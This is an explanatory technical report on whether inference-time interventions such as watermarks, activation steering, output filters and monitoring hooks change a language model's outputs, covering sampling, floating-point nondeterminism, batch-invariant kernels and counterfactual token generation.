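# What it means for an inference-time intervention to leave a language model's behavior unchanged

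## Where watermarks, steering, filters and monitoring hooks act on a model

An inference-time intervention changes how a trained language model runs, or how software picks words from it, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Common examples are watermarks, which leave a hidden statistical signature in the text; activation steering, which pushes the model's internal state toward some trait; output filters, which block or replace certain responses; and monitoring hooks, which copy out internal values for inspection. Developers often claim that the model behaves as before when they add one of these. They can mean that the output is identical character for character, that each response is as likely as it was, or only that the model still passes its tests. An intervention can meet one of these standards and fail another, depending largely on where it acts in the process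 of generating text.

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, each about the size of a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries. Software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every vector using information from earlier tokens. These intermediate values are the model's activations, with one vector for each layer at each token position.

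After the last layer, a single vector $h$ summarizes the context. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the next step as an inner product. Each token $w$ in the vocabulary has a vector $e_w$ of its own, and its raw score, or logit, is $z_w = \langle h, e_w \rangle$. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, the next-token distribution:

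$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w/T)}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_v/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Lowering it concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. Operators often also truncate the distribution, keeping only the most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is", and suppose for illustration that only four tokens have any chance of coming next.

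| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
| a | 3 | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| located | 2 | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Lyon | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% |

At this point the model has produced a probability distribution over candidates for the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Most other methods draw at random, which is equivalent to dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities and choosing the token whose piece contains a uniformly random number. At T = 1, the number 0.40 selects "Paris", while 0.95 selects "a", whose piece runs from 0.934 to 0.981. In the second case, the reply might become "a city on the Seine".

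Serving software usually makes the draw in a different but equivalent way. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, note, most modern engines use the Gumbel-max trick. The software adds a separate random number $G_w$ to each $z_w/T$ and takes the token with the highest total. Each $G_w$ equals $-\log(-\log U)$, with $U$ uniform between 0 and 1. The probabilities come out right because, with $s_w = z_w/T$ and $S = \sum_v e^{s_v}$, the chance that token $w$ wins is

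$$\int_0^\infty e^{s_w} e^{-Sy}\,dy = \frac{e^{s_w}}{S},$$

which is the softmax again. In both methods the random numbers, the sampling noise, carry no information about language. Once they are fixed, the logits determine the token completely.

The software then appends the token to the context and runs the model again, repeating until it draws an end marker or the response reaches a length limit. One different draw therefore alters every distribution after it. How often a draw differs depends on the prompt. Aboulalaâ contrasts the France prompt with "The story begins with", after which the distribution is flat and the noise strongly affects which token is chosen.

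### Four points of entry

A monitoring hook is code attached to a layer to copy its activations as the model computes them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes these values as ordinarily "used, then discarded". A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can turn the copy into a score, such as the likelihood that a request is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applies probes to one layer from the middle of Google's model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the France example, the hook stores a vector partway up the stack and leaves the four logits unchanged at 6, 3, 2 and 0.

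Activation steering attaches at the same place but changes the activations instead of only reading them. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for the serving engine vLLM that can do either, and calls reading "passive programming" and writing "active programming". The usual steering method adds a fixed vector $d$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations. If it is added to $h$ itself, the logit of token $w$ becomes $\langle h + \alpha d, e_w \rangle = z_w + \alpha\langle d, e_w \rangle$. If the added term is −1 for "Paris", +2 for "Lyon" and zero for the other two tokens, the probability of "Lyon" rises from 0.2% to 4.0%. Developers generally steer at an earlier layer. Every later layer then transforms the addition, so no formula this simple predicts the result.

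Watermarks act after the last layer. Some raise the logits of tokens that a secret key selects. Others leave the logits unchanged and replace true sampling noise with pseudorandom numbers computed from the key and the recent text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google put into its Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text works at the sampling step, with a random seed that depends on the key and the last four tokens. A logit watermark that added 1 to the logits of "a" and "Lyon" would raise the probability of "a" from 4.7% to 11.7%. A watermark on the noise keeps the probability at 4.7% and uses the key to determine which token is drawn. Both kinds can embed little signal at the France prompt, because one token holds nearly all the probability.

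An output filter acts on the text a model produces. It is typically a second model that classifies the first model's response and then blocks it, replaces it or has the first model sample another. The filter can start before the response is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that scores the prompt and then checks the response in batches of tokens as it streams out, always in the context of the question. The user sees the answer "Paris" unless the filter rejects it, and a rejection changes what the user sees without changing the model's own probabilities.

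### The model and the system around it

Like a filter, a monitoring hook can change the product's behavior without changing the model's, because developers rarely install hooks only to observe. In the setup that Kramár and colleagues describe, a probe score above a threshold can trigger a mitigation in place of further generation. The hook changes no activations or logits, yet a user who would have received an answer may get a refusal.

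Cunningham and colleagues ran their production filter, whose first stage is a probe on activations, in shadow deployment. It scored live traffic without acting on the scores, so users saw no difference. The filter flagged 0.05% of that traffic, which means it would intervene in about one exchange in 2,000 if it were turned on.

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, lists what else can come between the weights and the reader: hidden instructions, retrieved documents, steering, logit adjustments and sampling settings. His central result is that outputs alone cannot reveal which of these is at work. Let $P$ be the model's next-token distribution and $Q$ any other distribution that gives no probability to tokens $P$ rules out. Adding $\log(Q(w)/P(w))$ to each logit makes the softmax multiply $P(w)$ by $Q(w)/P(w)$, so the system serves exactly $Q$. An outside observer sees what a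 different model would have produced without any intervention. The argument is conceptual, and Camargo offers no evidence that any provider secretly does this. But it implies that a difference in the text is evidence about the system as a whole, and not necessarily about the model.

Systems do deviate from their models in practice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services for four Llama models with the weights Meta released, and found that 11 had a different output distribution. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's serving software that prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled. It went undetected for weeks, while some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

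### Why the claim matters

Evaluators often test a model in a different configuration from the one the public uses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) states that the company gave outside evaluators an early snapshot to test its refusal policy, reported its results on the final version unless otherwise stated, and released the model with safeguards. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research organization FAR.AI, most AI companies publish evaluations from either before or after they apply safety measures, but not both.

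Guidance for evaluators favors testing what people will use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that test conditions reflect, as far as practical, the conditions in which the model will operate. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers providers of models and excludes AI systems, but its signatories recognize that a model's risk assessment should consider the system architecture, other software the model may be integrated into, and the computing resources available when it runs.

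Testing every combination takes a lot of resources, and operators can change a filter or a watermark far more often than they can repeat a full evaluation. A claim of unchanged behavior lets them keep relying on an earlier result, which still holds if the altered model matches the tested one in the respect that the test measured.

### Notation and the criteria

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. $P$ is the base model, the same model run without the intervention, and $Q$ is the altered one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

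$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If "Paris" has probability 0.934, a full stop after it 0.9 and the end marker after that 0.95, the reply "Paris." has probability 0.934 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80. This report follows Dathathri and colleagues in using $P$ for the distribution after temperature and truncation, so that comparing it with $Q$ does not also measure a change in those settings. The sampling noise is $u$, a watermark key is $k$, and the model watermarked under that key is $Q_k$. For a filter, $Q$ describes the text that reaches the user, so it is a property of the system.

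The main criteria for "unchanged" are these:

- Identical output: on the same prompt and under the same running conditions, the altered run gives the same logits and tokens as the base run, bit for bit.
- The same answer from the same draw: for every $x$ and $u$, both models return the same $y$, even if their internal numbers differ slightly.
- The same distribution for one response: $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$ for every $y$, where a watermark's $Q$ is the average of $Q_k$ over keys.
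- The same behavior across many responses: a whole series of responses made under one secret key has the same joint probability as a series from the base model, or at least no efficient observer without the key can tell the two apart.
- Near equality: a stated distance between $P$ and $Q$, such as total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event), stays below a stated bound.
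- Change only where flagged: whatever the filter does not flag reaches the user exactly as the model wrote it.
- Specificity and retained abilities: the intervention shifts the trait it targets, and scores on everything else hold steady.

### What a claim of no change leaves open

The criteria differ in what they compare, what they average over, and how large a difference they allow. Claims of unchanged behavior often specify only some of these.

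A watermark on the noise can preserve the distribution exactly when averaged over keys, yet change it drastically over repeated questions to a single deployed system with a fixed key. Suppose the watermark computes the position of the dart from the key and the last four tokens, and one particular key gives 0.95 for the France prompt. Under that key, the next token is "a" every time. Averaged over all keys, "a" still comes up 4.7% of the time, exactly as in the base model.

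In an unusually complete live test of SynthID-Text, Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within the 95% confidence intervals. This is good evidence that users did not like the watermarked text any less. However, the test covers only responses that users chose to rate, and each rating applies to a single response. The researchers acknowledge that in this configuration the watermark somewhat reduces the variety between responses, which ratings of single responses would hardly reflect.

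A test of statistical significance doesn't establish how much change in behavior is tolerable. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the company's first filter of this type, reported a refusal rate on production traffic "not statistically significantly higher" than without the filter. Anthropic's page on the successor reports that the first filter increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The two statements are compatible because a sample can be too small to confirm a real difference. If the 0.38% means percentage points, the filter adds 3,800 refusals per million harmless requests, and whether that counts as "unchanged" depends on the tolerance chosen.

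Ko and colleagues make the least specific of the three claims. They say their plug-in's passive mode reads activations "while keeping the model generation intact", but give no measure or margin. The quoted phrase most naturally means identical output, which even an unmodified model doesn't always produce when rerun. When Karvonen and colleagues reran honest outputs with the same random seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Small numerical differences in the logits caused the mismatches.

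## Identical output, bit for bit, and the case of monitoring hooks

Identical output is the strictest criterion, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. Both assume the same prompt, settings and sampling noise. The weaker form requires the same tokens, while the stronger form requires the same logits, to the last bit, at every step, which guarantees the same tokens. Tokens can match even when logits differ. If an intervention lowers the logit of "Paris" in the France example from 6 to 5, greedy decoding still returns "Paris" because it still has the highest logit.

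Whether output is identical under the same settings depends on what those settings include. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, ask whether the input includes the whole state of the system: the hardware type, the software versions and the other requests the server is handling. If it does, a typical serving engine is deterministic. If the input is only the prompt, almost no commercial service is deterministic, with or without a hook.

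### Why a copying hook passes on paper

A monitoring hook copies the model's activations, and no later step of the computation uses the copy, so the logits are the same function of the prompt as before. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI, a capture system whose hook sends the activations to a buffer in one line of code and returns them unchanged in the next. The output should be identical as long as no alarm from the monitor blocks the response.

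On a real server, rounding can still make it differ.

### Rounding, batch size and flipped tokens

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. BF16, a 16-bit format in which many models run, stores 7 binary digits after the leading one, so neighboring numbers just above 1 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again. The 32-bit format FP32 stores 23 binary digits after the leading one and gives the same sum in both orders here, but order can still change other FP32 sums.

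*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that running a language model ordinarily involves no additions whose order depends on which processor core finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) also gives identical results every time. The post therefore rejects the common explanation that a language model's output varies because a GPU runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

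The post traces the variation to batching. A server handles many users' requests together, and its kernels (the routines that run on the GPU) divide the work according to the size of the batch. When the batch is large, one core can add up a whole row of numbers. When the batch is small, assigning one core to each row would leave other cores idle, so the kernel may split each row among several cores and combine their subtotals. This changes the order of addition, which can change the rounding. Users can't see or control the server's load, so the rounding looks random to them. A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others share the batch.

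Rounding errors change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picked a different word in each run, and the two runs continued from different texts after that.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities vary between runs. It ran questions 50 times each on a single GPU, alongside other randomly chosen questions, and compared the runs only up to the first token that differed. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax. With two candidate tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the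 probability $p$ of either one by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. For $\delta = 0.04$, that is one percentage point at $p = 0.5$ and 0.04 points at $p = 0.99$. Rounding is therefore much less likely to change a reply like "Paris" than a long answer with many open choices of wording.

### A thousand runs at temperature 0

To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The lab used greedy decoding (temperature 0) and generated 1,000 tokens per response. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

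All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Those 8 runs can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct completions, so at least 72 came from the other 992 runs, which diverged later.

With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. These kernels fix the order of addition in advance. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide the work the same way for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, requires a different method because the engine may process a long text in several pieces. The attention kernel uses sections of fixed length. It divides 1,000 positions into three sections of 256 and one of 232, where the usual method might make four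 of 250.

In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the standard engine took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses, and the first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, about 60% more than the standard engine. The team had put little effort into optimization, so these times show that determinism was practical in 2025, but not how small the slowdown could be.

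### Twelve configurations and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested how much such differences affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives results for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first three numeric columns show the standard deviation of accuracy across configurations, in percentage points. The last three show the standard deviation of response length in tokens, averaged over problems.

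| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which gives rounding errors more chances to change a token. The differences in accuracy look large partly because the test is so small that one problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the first model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16, 1.12 in FP16 (a 16-bit format with 10 binary digits after the leading one) and 0.12 in FP32. Even so, the text of more than 90% of that model's MATH500 responses diverged somewhere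 in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

FP32 makes rounding less likely to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, but it doesn't keep the order of addition constant. Runs therefore often produce the same tokens, though their logits can still differ. FP32 also roughly doubles memory use and running time. LayerCast, a compromise, stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

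### What installing a hook can alter

A hook can affect the output by changing how the engine does its arithmetic. Compilers often fuse neighboring operations into a single kernel, which can hold intermediate values in FP32. A hook between those operations needs the intermediate value in memory, so the kernel writes it out, usually rounded to BF16, and the next kernel starts from the rounded value.

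Yu and colleagues checked this one hook point at a time on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, running in the vLLM engine. In BF16, hooks on the queries and keys (the vectors attention uses to match tokens) changed the model's output. Hooks on the values that attention combines, on attention's output, on the feed-forward blocks and on the final logits left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. In FP32, hooks at every accessible point left it unchanged.

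These results may not carry over to other models or settings, because fusion depends on the configuration. vLLM's documentation page *Fusion torch.compile passes* lists some fusions that operators must turn on, and others that apply only when the engine is processing few tokens or only when it is processing many. The engine can therefore switch kernels as its load changes, even with no hook installed.

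Some monitors need a different kernel. The standard attention kernel, FlashAttention, never stores the attention scores, which measure how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system that replaces it with a variant that also saves every score above a threshold $\tau$. One token's scores add up to 1, so at most $1/\tau$ of them, or ten when $\tau = 0.1$, can exceed the threshold. Saving scores this way increased the time per generated token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recalculating them.

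Hooks can also change how the engine launches its kernels. For speed, engines record the sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it for each token. Ordinary Python hooks can't run during the replay, so the engine has to launch each operation separately, and it may then use kernels that round differently. When Blum and colleagues steered a single layer, two research tools that work this way, NNsight and TransformerLens, increased the time per token by 154% and 443%. OrigaMI, which builds its hooks into the graph, increased it by 1.2%.

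Delay doesn't change any sum by itself, but it changes which requests are on the server at the same time. Memory use does too. In one test, Blum and colleagues attached five sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into interpretable features, to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, and the server could handle about 35 requests at once, compared with about 50 after the operators removed them and reclaimed the memory. The test measured speed, not whether the generated text changed. But with ordinary kernels, a smaller batch can change the order of addition, so the autoencoders could change a token even in a response that none of them inspects.

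### Three capture tools compared

The evidence for "unchanged" varies among three tools for the vLLM engine: IBM's plug-in vLLM Hook, vLLM's own extraction feature, and DMI. Schmitt-Ulms explains the extraction feature in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. The engine could already pass hidden states (the activations between layers) to a small draft model that predicts upcoming tokens to save time. The feature installs a dummy draft model that only stores what it receives.

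| Tool | What it captures | Reported slowdown | Reported effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Hidden states, queries and keys | "Small", with no figure | "Intact", with no test |
| vLLM's own extraction | Hidden states at chosen layers, for the prompt only | 41.7% lower prompt throughput at batch size 32 | None reported |
| DMI | Hidden states, queries, keys, values, feed-forward activations and logits, for prompt and response | 2.7% in the same test; about 6% in live serving | Identical bits at most hook points; queries and keys differ in BF16 |

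The 41.7% and 2.7% figures come from ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a comparison by DMI's own developers. It excludes the overhead of saving data to disk, and the gap is much smaller at batch size 1, where throughput fell by 20.4% and 14.0%. DMI captured about 13 times as much data per token. Both tools produce large volumes of data. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of hidden states for an 8,000-token prompt take up 268 MB.

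Yu and colleagues found that at one request per second, users of an earlier version of vLLM Hook waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in. That version prevented the engine from replaying its CUDA graphs. Ko and colleagues build capture into the graphs by default in version 1, so those delays are a poor guide to the current plug-in's speed.

IBM's documentation page, *vLLM.hook*, describes the plug-in's captured states as "numerically equivalent" to those from vLLM's own extraction. This is evidence that the tool copies the right numbers, but it doesn't show that the output is unchanged, because two tools can record the same activations while both disturb the run in the same way. Showing that requires a comparison with the logits or text of a run that has no hook, and among these three tools only DMI reports one. Blum and colleagues report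 that OrigaMI's output matches plain vLLM's token for token when no steering is active. This is the weaker form of the criterion, but it does test whether the output changes.

### When the hook writes back a reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder can be attached in a way that only reads, as in OrigaMI, or in a way that replaces the activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a long list of feature strengths $s$, most of them zero. Its decoder adds up one fixed vector per active feature, $d_i$, plus a constant $b$, to rebuild the original:

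$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_i s_i d_i, \qquad \varepsilon = a - \hat{a}$$

The reconstruction $\hat{a}$ misses part of $a$, and $\varepsilon$ is that missing part. If the hook sends $\hat{a}$ to the next layer in place of $a$, every later layer receives different inputs. Suppose the autoencoder sits just before the logits in the France example, and $\varepsilon$ contributed 2 to the logit of "Paris" and nothing to the others. The logit of "Paris" then falls to 4 and its probability falls from 93.4% to 65.7%. Greedy decoding still picks "Paris", so a test that compared only that token would miss a large change.

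Adding the error back solves this, since $\hat{a} + \varepsilon = a$. Researchers can then edit one feature and leave the rest alone. If they change feature $i$ from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ and keep the old $\varepsilon$, the next layer receives

$$a + (s_i' - s_i)\,d_i,$$

which is the original activation plus a steering vector. When the edit is zero, nothing changes.

In exact arithmetic, adding the error back always restores the original activation, but rounding can prevent this. For example, with three significant digits, an autoencoder might reconstruct an activation of 0.00123 as 1.00. The error is −0.99877, which rounds to −0.999, and adding it back gives 0.001. Errors this large should be rare in a good autoencoder, but identical bits require software that passes on the stored original whenever there is no edit.

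### Replay, and the noise floor

Bitwise equality is most useful to people who need to rerun a computation. An engineer who changes a kernel can check that nothing else changed, and an investigator can replay a harmful response exactly and inspect the activations behind it. It also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own output. Thinking Machines Lab found that small mismatches between the software that generated text and the software that trained on it caused training to collapse partway through unless the team corrected for them. When the results were bitwise identical, training ran smoothly without the correction.

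Joshi and colleagues accept that bitwise determinism is useful for debugging and regression tests but oppose it as a default. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over responses, and that one fixed answer per prompt hides rare dangerous ones. This is a good objection to judging a model by a single greedy response. It is weaker against batch-invariant kernels, which make the probabilities reproducible and still let the operator draw as many different samples as needed.

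Identical text is too strict a test for a hook on an ordinary server, because the base model doesn't reliably reproduce its own text even without the hook. In the Feynman experiment, no completion appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so two runs picked at random differed more than 92% of the time. If a developer installed a hook and found that 93% of responses differed from an earlier run, they would have learned almost nothing about the hook.

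The fair comparison is with the noise floor, the difference that appears when the base model is compared with itself under ordinary running conditions. Let $D$ be any measure of difference between runs, such as the share of responses that don't match, and let $P$ and $P'$ be separate runs of the base model. The change to attribute to the hook is

$$\text{average } D(P, Q) - \text{average } D(P, P').$$

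Averages matter because a hook that always rounds a value the same way can shift every run in the same direction by less than the noise in any single run. The runs with and without the hook should also differ only in the hook. According to the documentation page for ProjectDMX's *DMI*, running the tool in vLLM means switching off the engine's cache of compiled code, so the base runs should have that cache off too.

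The noise floor depends on the conditions. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches on one GPU when the other requests in the batch changed, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller batches when they varied the number of GPUs. A developer who measured the floor across all 12 of Yuan and colleagues' configurations could dismiss a five-point loss on AIME as noise, even if the product runs on a single configuration where the base model's score barely varies.

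## The same answer from the same random draw

Suppose a model refuses a borderline request half the time. The software draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the model refuses whenever $u$ is below 0.5. After an intervention, it refuses whenever $u$ is 0.5 or above. The refusal rate is still 50%, so sampling new responses would not reveal a difference, however many were sampled. But everyone who received an answer without the intervention would have received a refusal with it, and vice versa.

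This intervention preserves the distribution but fails per-sample preservation, which requires the same answer from the same random draw. To test for per-sample preservation, an evaluator fixes the sampling noise, runs both models on the same prompt and compares the responses. Bit-for-bit identity guarantees that the responses match on every draw, and matching on every draw guarantees the same distribution, but neither implication holds in reverse.

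### Interventions and counterfactuals

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning to language models. Association concerns patterns in a system that nobody has changed, such as how often a model refuses. Intervention concerns what happens after someone changes the system. For example, an engineer steers the model, samples new responses and counts the refusals. A counterfactual concerns a single past event, such as whether the response a user received yesterday would have been a refusal if steering had been on. New samples can't answer this question because they are generated with new random noise.

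Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a reply that gives blue as the model's favorite color and adds that it is the color of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples the rest again, the new text may be a thank-you to the user for asking. Reusing the original noise keeps the form of the reply but replaces the sea with lavender.

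Storing that noise directly would take one number per vocabulary entry for every token. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator instead, which takes 16 integers per token in the software library PyTorch, and regenerate the noise when they need it.

### How often two models can agree

A coupling is a rule that pairs each output of one model with an output of another while leaving each model's own distribution as it was. Sharing the sampling noise is one coupling, and drawing the two outputs independently is another. No coupling can make both models return $y$ more often than the model that returns it less often, so

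$$\Pr[y_P = y_Q] \le \sum_y \min(P(y), Q(y)) = 1 - D_{TV}(P, Q),$$

where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If an intervention raises the refusal rate from 50% to 60%, at least 10% of responses must change, whatever the sampler.

Some coupling always reaches this limit. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) gives the standard procedure, which draws $y$ from $P$ and keeps it with probability $\min(1, Q(y)/P(y))$. Otherwise, it replaces $y$ with an output that is more likely under $Q$ than under $P$, chosen with probability proportional to the difference. In the refusal example, this keeps every refusal and turns one answer in five into a refusal, so 90% of responses stay the same.

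The distributions therefore set only a minimum on how many individual responses change. In the opening example the minimum is zero, yet every response changes. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) makes the general point with a binary example in which the same output data are compatible with counterfactual probabilities of 0 and 1. Suppose the refusal rate is 50% both with and without the intervention. Half the draws might always lead to refusal and the other half never, in which case the intervention changes nothing. Or half might lead to refusal only when the intervention is on and the other half only when it is off, in which case it changes every outcome. We can't tell which is true without knowing how the sampler works.

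### Gumbel noise and inverse sampling

Inverse sampling, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, and the Gumbel-max trick both give the right probabilities, but they can pair two models' outputs very differently when the models share the same random draw.

Suppose that, when prompted to name a fruit, the base model outputs "apple" or "plum" with 50% probability each, and the altered model outputs "apple" or "pear" with 50% probability each.

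| How the two draws are paired | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 25% |
| Inverse sampling, pieces in the order apple, plum, pear | 50% |
| Inverse sampling, pieces in the order plum, apple, pear | 0% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 33.3% |
| Best possible coupling | 50% |

With the second order, $u = 0.3$ gives "plum" from the base model and "apple" from the altered one, while $u = 0.7$ gives "apple" from the base model and "pear" from the altered one. The two models never produce the same word from the same draw, although each produces "apple" half the time. The order comes from the vocabulary's numbering, which is arbitrary.

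The Gumbel result doesn't depend on the order. Daliri and colleagues prove that shared Gumbel noise produces the same token with probability

$$\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sum_i \max(P_i/P_j,\; Q_i/Q_j)},$$

where $j$ runs over the tokens that both models can produce. Here that is only "apple", and each of the three fruits contributes 1 to its denominator, giving 1/3. The agreement is never below $(1 - D_{TV})/(1 + D_{TV})$, also 1/3 here, and no method that relies on shared noise alone can guarantee more. It is often higher. For probabilities of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), it reaches the maximum of 2/3, and on next-token distributions from real language models it often came close to the maximum.

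Gumbel noise also has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can win only if its logit rose relative to the original winner's. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the logits before and after the intervention. If token $a$ won before and $b$ wins after, then $s_a + G_a > s_b + G_b$ and $s'_b + G_b > s'_a + G_a$. Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves $s'_b - s_b > s'_a - s_a$.

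Inverse sampling lacks this property. In the France example, a watermark that adds 1 to the logits of "a" and "Lyon" moves the piece for "a" from 0.934–0.981 to 0.862–0.978. A draw of 0.98 then gives "located" instead of "a", even though the watermark raised the logit of "a" and didn't change the logit of "located". With Gumbel noise, an answer of "a" would have stayed the same.

Sharing noise also reduces the number of samples needed to compare models. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that two identical copies of a model can score differently on a benchmark just because their random draws differ. If $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the two models' scores, shared noise reduces the variance of their difference by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_P, R_Q)$ without changing the expected difference. Across several benchmarks, this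 cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%.

Beckers objects to making the answers to such questions depend on the sampler. If a server seeds its sampler with the time of day, the answer to "what would the model have written for another prompt?" changes when someone adds "and if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday?" Beckers prefers to treat the draw as truly random and to answer by running the model again. If we extend this view from changed prompts to changed models, the altered model's answer is a new draw from $Q$, and per-sample preservation adds nothing to equality of distribution. This is a good argument against saying that a response "would have been the same" without naming a sampler, but it is much weaker when the operator has recorded the noise, because replaying it on a known sampler gives a definite answer.

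### Recovering the noise behind a sentence

Often nobody has recorded the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a way to infer it from the text, which they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. At each position, the observed token must have had the highest total of logit and noise. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It draws a value for the winning total, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$.
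2. It draws totals for all the other tokens, with the winning total as an upper limit.
3. It subtracts each token's logit from its total, which leaves the noise.

If the France prompt produced "a", for example, the recovered noise for "a" must exceed that for "Paris" by more than 3, the difference between their logits. Many sets of noise satisfy this, so the method returns one plausible set at random. Adding that set to the altered model's logits gives one version of what it would have written.

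The researchers applied this to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. They took the first five words of 500 random sentences from English Wikipedia, had the original model continue each with up to 25 tokens, then recovered the noise and generated the counterfactual. Few of these sentences were related to the interventions, so a precise intervention should have left nearly all the continuations unchanged. The paper prints five randomly chosen pairs for each intervention, and the table shows how many of the five continuations were unchanged.

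| Intervention | Model | What it changes | Unchanged pairs, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT: move the Louvre to Rome | GPT2-XL | Weights | 4 |
| MEMIT: move koalas to New Zealand | GPT2-XL | Weights | 4 |
| Steering from male to female | GPT2-XL | Activations | 0 |
| Steering from male to female | Llama 3 8B | Activations | 0 |
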